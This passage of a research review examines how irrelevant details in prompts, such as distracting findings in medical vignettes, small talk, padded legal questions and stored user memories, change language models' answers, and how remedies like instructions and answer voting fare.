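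| Disruptive patient, second experiment | 51 | 41 | 63 | 50 |
| Look-alike case shown earlier | 55 | 39 | 75 | 75 |
| Article on a look-alike disease shown earlier | 70 | 56 | 50 | 50 |

A distracting finding strongly suggests a disease that the patient does not have. In one vignette, the patient has stomach cancer, but the altered versions add that the patient smokes, has long taken anti-inflammatory painkillers for osteoarthritis, and has a father who had a stomach ulcer. Some residents then diagnosed an ulcer, and ChatGPT made similar mistakes.

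GPT-4's accuracy seems to have dropped more than the residents' did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Its scores are consistent with 7, 4 and 3 correct answers out of 12, so a few cases may account for the whole result. Running the same cases many times reduces the randomness in the answers but doesn't make the cases more representative.

The painkillers are also relevant to the diagnosis, because they can cause ulcers. Suppose that the other findings make cancer three times as likely as an ulcer, and that long-term use of these painkillers is four times as common among ulcer patients as among cancer patients. The odds are then 4 to 3 in favour of an ulcer. A careful doctor would diagnose an ulcer and be wrong about this patient. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore reflect a reasonable use of misleading evidence, and the experiment can't show how much.

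The disruptive patients were aggressive, distrustful or contemptuous, and nothing in their behaviour pointed to a particular disease, but GPT-4 did worse on these cases. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that it treated the behaviour as a symptom, which is sometimes correct because some illnesses change how people behave. The drops in performance would also fit one extra mistake in each experiment, since one had six cases and the other had eight.

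The experiments in the last two rows of the table better test whether the mere presence of a detail biases the model. In one, the residents and the model first judged how likely a named diagnosis was for each of two patients, then diagnosed eight others, including some who looked similar but had different diseases. In the other, they first assessed a Wikipedia article on Q fever or Legionnaires' disease. Assessing the article lowered the residents' accuracy by about 15 percentage points but left GPT-4's unchanged. GPT-4 still gave the unbiased diagnoses when Schmidt and colleagues told it to keep the earlier cases in mind, and when they separately asked it whether the new cases resembled them.

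GPT-4's prompt therefore included the name of a tempting wrong disease, but this did not change the score. The stomach ulcer did mislead the model when it was part of the patient's family history. This suggests that mentioning a disease changes a diagnosis only if the model connects the disease to the patient. However, the two experiments had only eight and four cases and recorded only final answers, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

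### Exam questions with borrowed words

A detail about someone else can mislead a model when it appears in the question. *Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin et al., 2025) tested this with MedQA, a set of questions modeled on the US medical licensing exam. For each question, GPT-4o took a medical term from a wrong answer and wrote a sentence that used it in a clinically meaningless way. Some sentences used the term figuratively, and others applied it to a bystander, such as a relative or a pet.

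One question was about which virus had caused a six-year-old boy's painful urination and red urine. In the added sentence, the patient joked about a novel with a plot "as twisted as a single-stranded DNA". GPT-4o wrongly chose a virus with single-stranded DNA, and described the joke as a "hint" and a "direct clue". In another question, a man was found confused on the floor, and his aunt mentioned a friend who carried candy because of low blood sugar. GPT-4o diagnosed the man with low blood sugar.

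Figurative sentences lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 17.8 percentage points across the 29 models, and bystander sentences by 1.3 to 17.9. General open models lost nearly 11 points on average with either kind, while proprietary models lost just under 4. Reasoning models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the most robust, though they are now well behind the best models. Open models with extra medical training did about as badly as the general ones.

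GPT-4o's explanations suggest that it looked for a reason why the added sentence was there, as Claude Opus 4 did with the percentages in the counting questions. This is a fairly reasonable way to read an exam question, because examiners seldom include irrelevant details. But each added sentence also repeats words from a wrong option, so contextual entrainment could have contributed. Testing a sentence of the same form with a medical term that is not among the options would help to separate the two explanations.

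Relevant-looking text could cause a similar drop in accuracy. When Vishwanath and colleagues added the best-matching paragraph from a standard medical textbook, the change in accuracy ranged from −10.3 to +1.9 points, depending on the model.

Safrai, Azaria and colleagues (2024), in *Does small talk with a medical provider affect ChatGPT's medical counsel?*, used details that were less likely to seem relevant. They asked 35 people to write sentences about their recent activities as if talking to a friend, so that the sentences would have no bearing on a diagnosis. Removing the short ones left 143, such as "The person biked to the park and watched the birds for an hour." They inserted one after every sentence of 122 medical licensing questions, in both multiple-choice and open-ended form.

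With small talk added, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 66.8% to 56.6%. Most of the loss was on open-ended questions, where accuracy fell from 61.5% to 44.3%. GPT-4 scored 83.6% on the multiple-choice questions and 67.2% on the open-ended ones, with or without small talk.

In the example that Safrai and colleagues describe, GPT-3.5's wrong answer did not mention the small talk, though the small talk may still have influenced it. But adding small talk also roughly doubled the number of sentences and split the case into pieces, which could have caused errors regardless of what the small talk was about. The experiment therefore isn't good evidence that GPT-3.5 gave too much weight to any particular detail.

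GPT-4 ignored small talk but not the father's stomach ulcer, presumably because a bike ride doesn't suggest a disease. This fits the GSM-IC result that on-topic sentences did more harm than off-topic ones. It is less clear why GPT-4 ignored look-alike patients while GPT-4o was misled by the aunt's friend. The models differ, but so does the position of the detail, since the look-alike patients came up in a separate task and the friend appeared in the middle of the man's own case.

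### Asking whether a detail changes anything

Medical schools use script concordance tests to assess reasoning under uncertainty. The test-taker reads a case and a hypothesis (a possible diagnosis or plan), then gets a new piece of information and judges whether it makes the hypothesis more likely, less likely or neither, which is the right answer for an irrelevant detail. Giving a model this test comes close to asking it to run the counterfactual test itself.

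*Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* describes a medical benchmark for language models. According to The Gateway, the University of Alberta's student newspaper, it contains 750 items from ten international datasets, and 30% of them include irrelevant "red herrings". OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%, and GPT-4o scored 63.9%. Some models did as well as medical students, but none reached the level of senior residents. The magazine ICT&health reports that models often tried to justify the red herrings instead of dismissing them.

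The format may encourage this mistake, because asking how a fact changes the diagnosis implies that it might. But doctors faced the same implication and evidently handled it better than these 2025 models did.

### Typos, tone and layout

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed how patients' messages were written but tried to keep the medical content the same. They used about 200 messages, drawn from summaries of cancer patients and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. They made nine kinds of edit, then had four models, including GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 3, advise the patients. They also reran the original messages and subtracted the variation that arose by chance.

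They also tested seven of the edits on 1,333 diagnostic cases. The table gives some of the changes in percentage points. "Wrongly less care" means that a model switched to recommending self-care at home for a patient who needed more care.

| Edit | Advice on self-care changed | Wrongly less care | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | +12.9 | +5.9 | not tested |
| Uncertain language | +9.8 | +2.3 | not tested |
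| Gender swapped | +7.8 | +5.1 | −7.7 |
| Gender removed | +7.4 | +3.3 | −8.5 |
| Typos | +7.0 | +1.8 | −7.0 |
| Extra spaces | +6.4 | +3.1 | −8.7 |
| All capitals | +5.4 | +2.9 | −8.0 |

Extra spaces and capitals add no details, so a model's sensitivity to them is not salience bias. The patient's gender is a detail, and the researchers had removed cases where it might matter medically. Changing or removing it affected the advice only slightly more than adding spaces did, so on average there is little sign that the models gave gender special weight rather than being unstable under any edit. But the results differed between groups. With extra spaces, for example, models made about 7% more errors for women than for men.

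Colourful language had the largest effect on advice. It led to more advice to stay at home, even though a dramatic description could reasonably make symptoms sound more serious. A small model, Llama-3-8B, rewrote the messages and made them slightly longer, so it may have changed more than the tone.

Diagnostic accuracy fell by suspiciously similar amounts, given how different the edits are. Something common to all the edited versions may have caused part of the loss.

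Gourabathina and colleagues found no overall change in accuracy on the patient messages, even though individual recommendations changed. Accuracy can stay the same when some answers improve and others get worse, so GPT-4 may have answered some questions differently with and without small talk, even though its scores were identical.

Newer models also respond to a patient's writing style, but the effect seems small. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned 60 low-risk health questions into 4,320 prompts in English and Chinese, varying how formal the wording was and how much medical knowledge it suggested. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the wording suggested less medical knowledge, the answers left out slightly more information, a difference of 0.117 points on a five-point scale. Whether the wording was formal or colloquial made almost no difference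 to this score. Medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 answers.

Even this small effect may not be a mistake. The prompts that showed more knowledge used more precise terms and gave clearer context, so they may have called for more information. But Xu and colleagues penalised only missing information, not simple language, and a person who knows less about a vaccine presumably needs the age limits just as much.

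### Reassuring relatives and normal blood tests

ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, tells users how urgently to seek care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 60 vignettes in 16 versions each, producing 960 responses. Some versions included friends or relatives who played down the symptoms.

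These comments raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3% in cases where two levels of urgency were medically reasonable, but had no significant effect in cases with one correct answer. As with anchors, a modest boost in log-odds would matter most where the options are nearly tied. Nearly all the changed recommendations were still medically acceptable. A relative who has seen the patient may also have useful information, so the comment arguably deserves a little weight.

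A more worrying vignette described a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts who had considered a method. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave no test results, but in none of the 16 when it included normal results for thyroid function, blood counts and basic chemistry. Such results don't make someone with suicidal thoughts any safer. All 32 responses recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

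The banner may come from a separate safety system rather than the model's own judgment. It was also unreliable in general, appearing for only four of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts in a further test. The blood tests are therefore a clear example of an irrelevant detail coinciding with a dangerous change, but one pair of vignettes can't show how common such changes are.

Test results were very useful in other vignettes. In one, a 24-year-old with a sore throat and a slight fever could be safely monitored at home. When the vignette described only symptoms, ChatGPT Health recommended more urgent care than necessary 81% of the time. When the vignette also included a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count, it never did. A rule telling the system to ignore normal results would therefore prevent some mistakes but cause unnecessarily urgent recommendations in cases like this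 one.

Old medical records can also interfere with a diagnosis. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models on chest X-rays accompanied by up to five earlier reports from unrelated exams, such as a knee X-ray or a brain scan. Accuracy fell in every model, most in general-purpose open models and least in the leading proprietary ones. Old reports are more realistic distractors than jokes about DNA, but adding them also lengthens the prompt, which may account for some of the drop.

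### False details are a different problem

Unlike an irrelevant detail, which leaves the right diagnosis unchanged even if the reader believes it, a false detail would usually change the diagnosis if it were true. If a patient invents a stiff neck, a model that considers meningitis weighs the symptom appropriately but wrongly accepts it as real. To avoid this error, the model would have to treat the symptom as uncertain or check it, whereas it only has to ignore an irrelevant detail.

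*MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) compared false details with other difficulties in 7,225 simulated consultations. (MUDDLE is by a different Luo and colleagues.) Claude Opus 4.5 played the patients in 85 cases, with instructions to be, for example, incoherent, secretive or dishonest. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.5 Plus, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 each played the doctor. The table gives averages over these five models, calculated from the published scores.

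| Patient's behaviour | Correct diagnoses (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 78.8 | – |
| Vague | 79.5 | +0.7 |
| Incoherent | 81.2 | +2.4 |
| Occasionally contradictory | 75.8 | −3.1 |
| Withholds information | 68.9 | −9.9 |
| Denies findings | 68.5 | −10.3 |
| Fabricates details | 56.5 | −22.4 |

Poor expression did no significant harm. The incoherent patients talked more and revealed slightly more useful information, which the models evidently picked out from the rest. Typos and extra spaces did cause harm in *The Medium is the Message*. The results probably differ in part because the models here are newer and could ask questions, and rambling speech is also a different kind of flaw from a typo.

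Fabrication was the only behaviour that significantly lowered accuracy for all five models. The patients still revealed almost as much true information as before, so the models mostly had what they needed, but they also had false evidence. Asking more questions helped the models recover information that patients had withheld but did not reliably protect them against invented symptoms.

One patient had a dangerous reaction to an antipsychotic drug, with fever, stiffness and confusion. When the patient invented a headache and neck pain and denied some real findings, most of the models diagnosed meningitis. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about medication, learned that the patient was taking haloperidol, and made the correct diagnosis.

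*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* reports a similar contrast from simulations with six models and 1,273 exam cases. Ordinary dialogue changed accuracy by at most 6 points compared with a single written question, but accuracy fell markedly when the simulated patient reasoned in a biased way. How confidently a false statement is made may also matter. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) describes GPT-4o as fairly stable when information was missing but highly susceptible to definitive statements, which is closer to deference than to salience bias.

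Models sometimes fail to check a false detail properly even when they can. In *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), models answered requests by searching patient records. Their average success rate fell from 62.2% to 37.9% when the records were missing or did not match the request. GPT-4.1 correctly declined to give a result for most of these requests, but only 35.3% of those responses had the evidence to justify declining.

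### Details that turn out to matter

Patients often misjudge which details matter. In one of Luo and colleagues' cases, a 59-year-old man had positional vertigo, a harmless condition in which certain head movements cause brief dizziness. The simulated patient did not mention that the dizziness began when he changed position or that it lasted only about three minutes, because he thought these facts were irrelevant. These facts distinguish the condition from a transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood supply to the brain that can precede a stroke.

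When the patient only withheld information, all five models got the information from him and diagnosed vertigo. When he also invented details, four of them diagnosed the attack. Only Qwen 3.5 Plus was right, after asking whether the episode began when he changed his head position, for example by rolling over in bed.

Another patient, who was bleeding after a tooth extraction, did not mention bruising easily, swollen joints or a family history of bleeding. The models diagnosed ordinary bleeding from the extraction, but the patient had haemophilia. Swollen joints might look irrelevant in a question about a tooth, and a model that discarded everything off topic would miss the disease even if the patient mentioned them.

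*ClinEdge* (2026) tests for the opposite mistake, missing unusual details that matter. Experienced clinicians chose real cases that each contained a feature they expected to defeat pattern matching, then graded every step of the responses from seven current systems. All seven did poorly. Because the cases were chosen to be unusually hard, the results don't show how often models miss such details in ordinary practice. But they do show that giving less weight to odd details would not by itself make a model better at diagnosis.

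### Padded legal questions

People without a lawyer often have to describe their case without knowing which facts are legally relevant. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, point out that legal benchmarks leave out this difficulty because experts have already removed the irrelevant facts and organized the rest. In a US survey they cite, judges and court clerks said these litigants' filings omitted important facts or buried them in the story.

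To illustrate the problem, Lou and Shin tested three small OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini) on 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark of law exams. They put 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before each question and the same number after it. In another version, they put two such sentences between every sentence and answer choice. They also tried adding typing errors to every second, third or fourth word.

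Accuracy generally fell, and the ranking of the models changed. But with 100 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so small differences could easily be due to chance. Lou and Shin present the experiment as a starting point rather than definitive evidence. The models are also small and old, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the scenery from the effects of length and interruption.

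Lou and Shin chose scenery because nobody could mistake it for a legal fact, and they expect real but immaterial facts to do more harm. That seems likely, given the results from medicine and arithmetic, but such facts are harder to test. Suppose a tenant facing eviction for unpaid rent mentions that the heating broke. This could decide the case where the law lets tenants withhold rent over serious defects, but it might not matter elsewhere. Deciding whether the detail is irrelevant is part of the legal question, so an experimenter would need a lawyer to settle it for each case and jurisdiction.

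### From vignettes to practice

Vignettes let researchers run a counterfactual test, which is almost impossible with real patients. But the size of the effect in a set of vignettes is a poor estimate of how often it occurs in a clinic.

Exam writers choose what to include, so their questions contain few details without a purpose, while hospital records contain many routine entries. A model that handled exam questions badly because it expected every sentence to matter might do better with records, if it recognised the difference. It might also do worse, because records are longer and less orderly. Abinitha Gourabathina told MIT News that developers often train and test models on exam questions, but people then use the models for quite different tasks.

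Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies that tried to mislead or confuse medical models. They judged that only 11 used scenarios that could plausibly occur in practice, and counted both the small-talk study and the one with borrowed medical terms among the implausible ones. This is a good reason not to treat the 17.9-point loss as an error rate for hospitals. It matters less when the question is whether a detail's mere presence in the prompt affects the answer, because sentences with no plausible purpose can test that well.

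Real users create difficulties that a prewritten vignette leaves out. Luo and colleagues cite an experiment by Bean and colleagues (2025) in which models alone reached 94.9% accuracy but people using them reached only 34.5%. Irrelevant details may explain little of that gap, since Ramaswamy and colleagues note that users in such studies under-report their symptoms and misapply even correct advice.

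Doctors also have to decide what information to gather. A researcher quoted by Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, said that models are good at naming the final diagnosis when the data are complete but "struggle at the open-ended start of a case". A vignette that already mentions the dizziness on rolling over in bed can test whether a model gives that detail enough weight, but not whether the model would have asked about it.

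## Assistants that remember details about their users

An assistant with memory also brings in details from other conversations. Unlike the details in a medical vignette, which belong to the case in question, these details may come from something the user said months earlier for another purpose. Researchers call it over-personalisation when an assistant uses such details to answer a request that doesn't require them.

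Memory software saves short facts from each conversation, such as "The user likes Sichuan food". A common design uses retrieval-augmented generation to find the facts most similar to each new message and add them to the prompt. Another design keeps one written profile of the user and includes it every time. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes a system for Google's Gemini that can also search the user's emails and photos if the user allows it. The emails and photos often far exceed Gemini's context window, so the system selects and condenses what seems relevant, which Venkatachary calls context packing.

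A user who once asked for a Sichuan restaurant might now ask whether it will rain tomorrow. A system that always retrieves the five closest memories will do so even if none is about the weather, so the user's liking for Sichuan food may well end up in the prompt. The user did not mention it this time, so its presence in the prompt is little reason to think it matters.

### Questions unrelated to the user

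*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) has 1,700 questions for 20 simulated users and tests for three kinds of over-personalisation: irrelevance, sycophancy and repetition. Irrelevance means including personal details that the question doesn't need, and repetition means giving nearly the same answer to different questions.

The irrelevance questions are closest to the weather example, and 318 of them are "fully irrelevant". To build these, Hu and colleagues extracted each user's interests from long conversations, picked topics outside those interests, and had a language model write general questions about those topics. For example, a user who often talks about cooking asks about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS.

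GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for relevant answers that avoid unnecessary personal references. A plain forecast should score 1, while a forecast that recommends Sichuan hotpot for a rainy day should score lower. The model's scores correlated fairly well with human ones (about 0.68). The table gives average scores on the fully irrelevant questions, multiplied by 100. RAG means simple retrieval from old conversations, and the other three are dedicated memory systems.

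| Model | No memory | RAG | Mem0 | MemU | MemOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 78 | 48 | 38 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 69 | 32 | 26 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98 | 60 | 33 | 29 | 21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 53 | 23 | 24 | 23 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100 | 73 | 32 | 27 | 25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 71 | 38 | 27 | 34 |

The scores without memory are almost guaranteed, since a model with no information about the user has nothing personal to add. The other scores are averages, so a score of 38 doesn't mean that 62% of answers were bad. For example, a user called Evan asked what role young voters play in elections. GPT-4o-mini gave a sensible answer, but also mentioned Evan's children and compared each vote to the small healthy changes in his diet. That answer scored 0.5.

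Simple retrieval did the least harm with every model. The dedicated systems summarise conversations as statements about the user, which may be easier to work into a reply than an excerpt from an old chat. Better recall alone does not explain over-personalisation, because Mem0, one of the dedicated systems, scored 6% on a separate recall test with GPT-4o-mini, while simple retrieval scored 49%.

These scores don't measure how often memory makes answers worse in ordinary use, because Hu and colleagues kept only questions where it had done so. Human reviewers compared answers with and without memory, and about 40% of the candidate questions they reviewed qualified.

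The prompt also included instructions to act as the user's friend and, "when relevant", to use the memories to make the reply personal and engaging. In an example about budgeting, the memory text itself ended with an instruction not to violate any of the user's preferences. Because of these instructions, the low scores can't show that models use a memory where it doesn't belong merely because it is in the prompt.

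Some of the penalised answers also seem reasonable. A user called Audrey, who organises playdates for dogs, asked for a fun way to spend a free afternoon. The assistant suggested taking the dogs to the park and scored 0.2, because Hu and colleagues classify her question as "baiting", meaning that it only appears to concern the user's interests. Many dog owners would probably be happy with the suggestion.

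### Ignore, support or dominate

A benchmark called RPEval allows for cases like Audrey's. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, sort preferences into three levels according to how they should affect the answer to a particular question:

- **Ignore:** the preference would not improve the answer and might mislead. A liking for Sichuan food has no bearing on a question about the weather.
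- **Support:** the preference can improve the answer but is optional. The same liking could help with a request to order food.
- **Dominate:** the answer has to respect the preference. If the user is vegetarian, the assistant should not suggest steak.

GPT-4.1 generated everyday questions and then preferences to fit each level, and human annotators checked the 953 pairs in the test set. In the simplest task, a model receives one question and one preference and chooses the level. In a harder version, it receives three to eight preferences, all irrelevant, and must reject them all. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

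| | Ignore | Support | Dominate | Rejected every irrelevant preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86 | 100 | 98 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 78 | 82 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 34 | 96 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 58 | 82 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 84 | 24 | 12 |

Guessing would score 33% on the single-preference task. GPT-5 scored 12%, which means it consistently applied irrelevant preferences, even though the prompt told the models to judge whether each preference applied.

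The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the annotators worked from written criteria with examples of each level, and the models did not. Feng and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences. That is true of the three larger models in the table, but the smallest, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst on single preferences.

When the models wrote full answers, they rarely overlooked a useful preference. More often, they limited the answer to the user's known tastes or added unnecessary suggestions based on them. For example, an assistant that remembers that a user likes strong rhythms may recommend fast music when the user wants help falling asleep.

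Feng and colleagues attribute this partly to contextual entrainment. When a user asked for a gift for a cat, words from irrelevant preferences, such as "reunion" and "lively", became more probable in the answer. This suggests that a memory can affect the wording just by being in the prompt. But entrainment doesn't explain GPT-5's errors in the multiple-choice task, where the model had to judge the preference.

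### Newer models with long histories

In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on much longer histories. They started with over a million social-media events, pooled from groups of real users and resampled to protect privacy. They then used GPT-5.5 to turn these events into 200 simulated users with posts, messages, chatbot conversations and calendars. A liking for Sichuan food might appear in a user's history only as a few saved posts and a request to translate a menu, among about 400,000 tokens of other activity.

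The weather question would belong to the generic chatbot restraint task, in which the assistant should answer a general question without using the user's preferences. In another task, the assistant should not reveal a sensitive event, such as a divorce or an illness, when the user asks about something else. A third covers situations where personal details would be awkward or where the user has asked the assistant not to use them. The table gives scores on these three tasks and, for comparison, on questions where the assistant should personalise its answer.

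| Model and access to the history | General questions | Sensitive events | Should not personalise | Should personalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, full history | 85.2 | 64.2 | 78.5 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.5, written profile | 77.9 | 63.1 | 73.2 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.5, Mem0 | 74.9 | 58.4 | 76.4 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, full history | 75.1 | 38.0 | 59.7 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, written profile | 78.0 | 60.2 | 70.7 | 52.5 |
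| Claude Opus 4.8, searches files | 87.3 | 73.1 | 83.4 | 48.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, searches files | 81.9 | 77.3 | 79.7 | 44.1 |

The scores on general questions are far higher than those in OP-Bench, but the two sets are not comparable. Jiang and colleagues tested newer models and, unlike OP-Bench, did not select questions that models had already answered badly when using memory. The newer models are now about a generation behind the best.

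Replacing the full history with a written profile helped GPT-5.5 personalise its answers but made it worse at holding back personal details. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the profile improved both. It also cut the share of answers that leaked private information in the sensitive-event task from 36.6% to 6.5%.

To find out why, Jiang and colleagues added 40 raw posts to the prompt alongside the profile. When the posts were about sensitive events, the combined score for the three restraint tasks fell by 2.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 5.5 for Gemini. With ordinary posts, it changed by half a point or less. Extra details alone therefore had almost no effect, at least on this measure. The effect of the sensitive posts is harder to interpret, because one of the three tasks penalises mentioning sensitive events and the added posts gave the models more of them to mention.

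Jiang and colleagues also tested repetition. If a user asks a series of questions about dinner, Sichuan food is relevant to each of them, but an assistant that suggests it every time soon becomes tiresome. The models scored between 80% and 98% on this task, so they mostly avoided this kind of repetition.

A preference can also stop being relevant. After a short-term interest such as planning a cruise had ended, GPT-5.5 still relied on it in 26% of answers with a written profile and 51% with Mem0. The memory still matches the topic, so a search based on similarity would not filter it out.

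### Stored opinions and the layout of memories

A stored opinion can cause sycophancy as well as distraction. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) reports that the average rate of sycophantic failures rose from 19.3% without memory to between roughly 37.5% and 44.9% with it. Memories also affected the settings assistants chose when using tools, so the problem extends beyond stray remarks in a reply.

The effect of a memory depends partly on how the system presents it. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same memories either as a plain list or grouped by area of life. With the best grouping, memories from one area affected answers about other areas 8.8% less on average than with the plain list.

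### What users prefer

Ignoring every memory would prevent over-personalisation, but the assistant could then recommend steakhouses to users who had said they were vegetarian. Venkatachary gives the example of a traveller who asks for restaurants near the hotel. An assistant can answer this much better if it can look up the hotel booking and past reservations.

The best evidence on what people want comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study in which 87 people judged answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. For each question, the system retrieved nine of the person's memories, and a model answered once with them and once without. The person then chose the better answer and was not told to favour personalisation. The table shows the percentage of times people chose each answer under three instructions to the model.

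| Instruction to the model | Preferred with memory | Preferred without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3 | 40.6 | 16.1 |
| Use memories where relevant and appropriate | 38.7 | 41.9 | 19.4 |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6 | 49.3 | 16.2 |

Under the middle instruction, the overall result was close to a tie, but the models differed greatly. People preferred the answers with memory from Claude Opus 5 (48% to 37%) and GPT-5.2 (44% to 35%), but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without memory (60% to 31%). Memory can evidently improve some models' answers.

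The study does not show how often memory helps or harms in everyday use, because the researchers chose the 15 of each person's 100 candidate questions where memory seemed to change the answer most. When ten participants repeated some of their judgments three days later, they favoured the same answer as before 68% of the time.

Automatic evaluators chose the answers with memory much more often than people did. A company that relied on such evaluators to improve its assistant could therefore make it more personal than users want.

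### Reports from deployed products

Google acknowledges the problem in Gemini. Venkatachary calls it "tunnel vision" and gives several examples. Gemini might plan a trip to Australia around coffee shops because the user likes them, or keep mentioning that the user is a software engineer. If the user asks what kind of socks to buy, it might suggest only running socks because the user has a marathon coming up. This example is more debatable than the one about Sichuan food and the weather, because the marathon is somewhat relevant to the choice of socks, though it should not rule out all other kinds.

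Google's launch post, *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, warns about over-personalised answers and asks users to give them a thumbs-down. A Tom's Guide reviewer found, in *I turned off Gemini Personal Intelligence for a week*, that Gemini stopped bringing up details from unrelated chats once the feature was off. Feng and colleagues examined 100 bad answers from another company's assistant and found the same kinds of fault as in their benchmark.

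These reports confirm that over-personalisation happens outside experiments, but none shows how common it is. Venkatachary gives no rate, and Feng and colleagues deliberately collected failures. A company could measure the rate by answering a random sample of real requests both with and without memory, and asking the users which answer they prefer. Complaints are a poor substitute, because someone who gets only running socks never sees the answer Gemini would have given without knowing about the marathon.

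## Trials of remedies

A remedy for salience bias should stop a model from using irrelevant details without making it neglect relevant ones. Most trials test only whether the model stops using irrelevant details. Researchers add one to a prompt, apply the remedy and count the errors. To measure any harm the remedy does, they also have to test it on clean prompts, which contain no irrelevant details, and on prompts where the same kind of detail determines the answer.

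Developers can change the instructions, the way the model answers, the material it reads or the model itself. Switching off attention heads, which changes the model, recovered less than a quarter of the accuracy lost to an added fact.

### Telling the model what to ignore

Shi and colleagues added the instruction "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" before the worked example in their arithmetic prompts. On problems with a distractor, code-davinci-002's accuracy rose from 72.4% to 77.8%. It scored 95% without distractors, so the instruction recovered about a quarter of the loss. The number of problems it solved in every version rose from 6 to 15 out of 100. With other prompting methods, and with the related model text-davinci-003, accuracy rose by between 0.4 and 3.1 points.

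Another remedy was to teach by example, adding an irrelevant sentence to the worked problem in the prompt and leaving it out of the solution. This raised accuracy to 76.8%. Combining the example with the instruction gave 78.1%, hardly more than the instruction alone, so the two probably help in much the same way.

The conversational explanation predicts this improvement, because the instruction weakens the assumption that every sentence has a purpose. But most of the loss remained, and the model still had to work out which sentence was irrelevant. Both models are from 2022, and the 2025 models solved the hardest of these problems without the instruction.

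The same approach failed on moral dilemmas. Shaw and colleagues told models to ignore morally irrelevant circumstances, but this did not consistently reduce the effect of the distractors, and the effect grew in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. They conclude that the biases are deeply embedded, though an instruction tried on a few mostly small models is weak evidence for that. Perhaps the instruction failed because the models treated the details as relevant. Qwen3-4B, for example, reasoned that an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood.

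For the impossible tasks in SaliTrap, Wu and colleagues wrote three prefixes that direct attention to the missing requirement instead of away from the numbers:

- **Check prerequisites:** before answering, check whether the tools, materials and conditions meet the real-world requirements of the task. If they don't, say so and stop.
- **Verdict in steps:** state in one sentence whether the task is feasible. If it isn't, explain why and stop. Otherwise continue.
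- **Warning:** the question may contain a hidden premise that is impossible, so judge that before deciding how to answer.

They ran each prefix on all 1,145 items with two models. The table gives percentages of answers.

| Prefix | GLM-5.1, avoided the trap | GLM-5.1, noticed late or never | DeepSeek V4 Pro, avoided the trap | DeepSeek V4 Pro, noticed late or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9 | 27.1 | 13.4 | 43.0 |
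| Check prerequisites | 57.4 | 0.4 | 42.5 | 5.0 |
| Verdict in steps | 43.8 | 0.2 | 32.1 | 1.2 |
| Warning | 47.8 | 5.1 | 34.7 | 12.2 |

With the verdict prefix, GLM-5.1 almost always flagged the problem early, yet it avoided fewer than half the traps. In most of the other cases, it apparently called the task infeasible and then did the calculation anyway, despite the prefix's instruction to stop. Wu and colleagues suggest that the rigid format led the model to give a perfunctory verdict and then ignore it. The prefixes are therefore better at getting models to mention a problem than to act on it.

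### Changing how the model answers

Self-consistency means running the same prompt many times with some randomness and taking the most common final answer. Shi and colleagues used 20 runs per problem and, unusually, also reported the effect on the clean problems. The table gives the percentage of problems that code-davinci-002 solved.

| Prompting method | Clean, one run | Distractor, one run | Clean, vote | Distractor, vote |
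|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worked example | 95 | 72.4 | 96 | 88.1 |
| Splitting into subproblems | 94 | 77.5 | 99 | 93.4 |
| Writing a program | 83 | 54.4 | 91 | 74.6 |
| No worked example | 44 | 29.0 | 76 | 64.3 |

Voting did not lower accuracy on problems without a distractor, and in the first row it reduced the accuracy lost to a distractor from about 23 points to 8. In the last row, it raised accuracy by 35 points with a distractor and by 32 points without one, so nearly all of that gain was unrelated to distraction. Voting requires 20 times as many runs.

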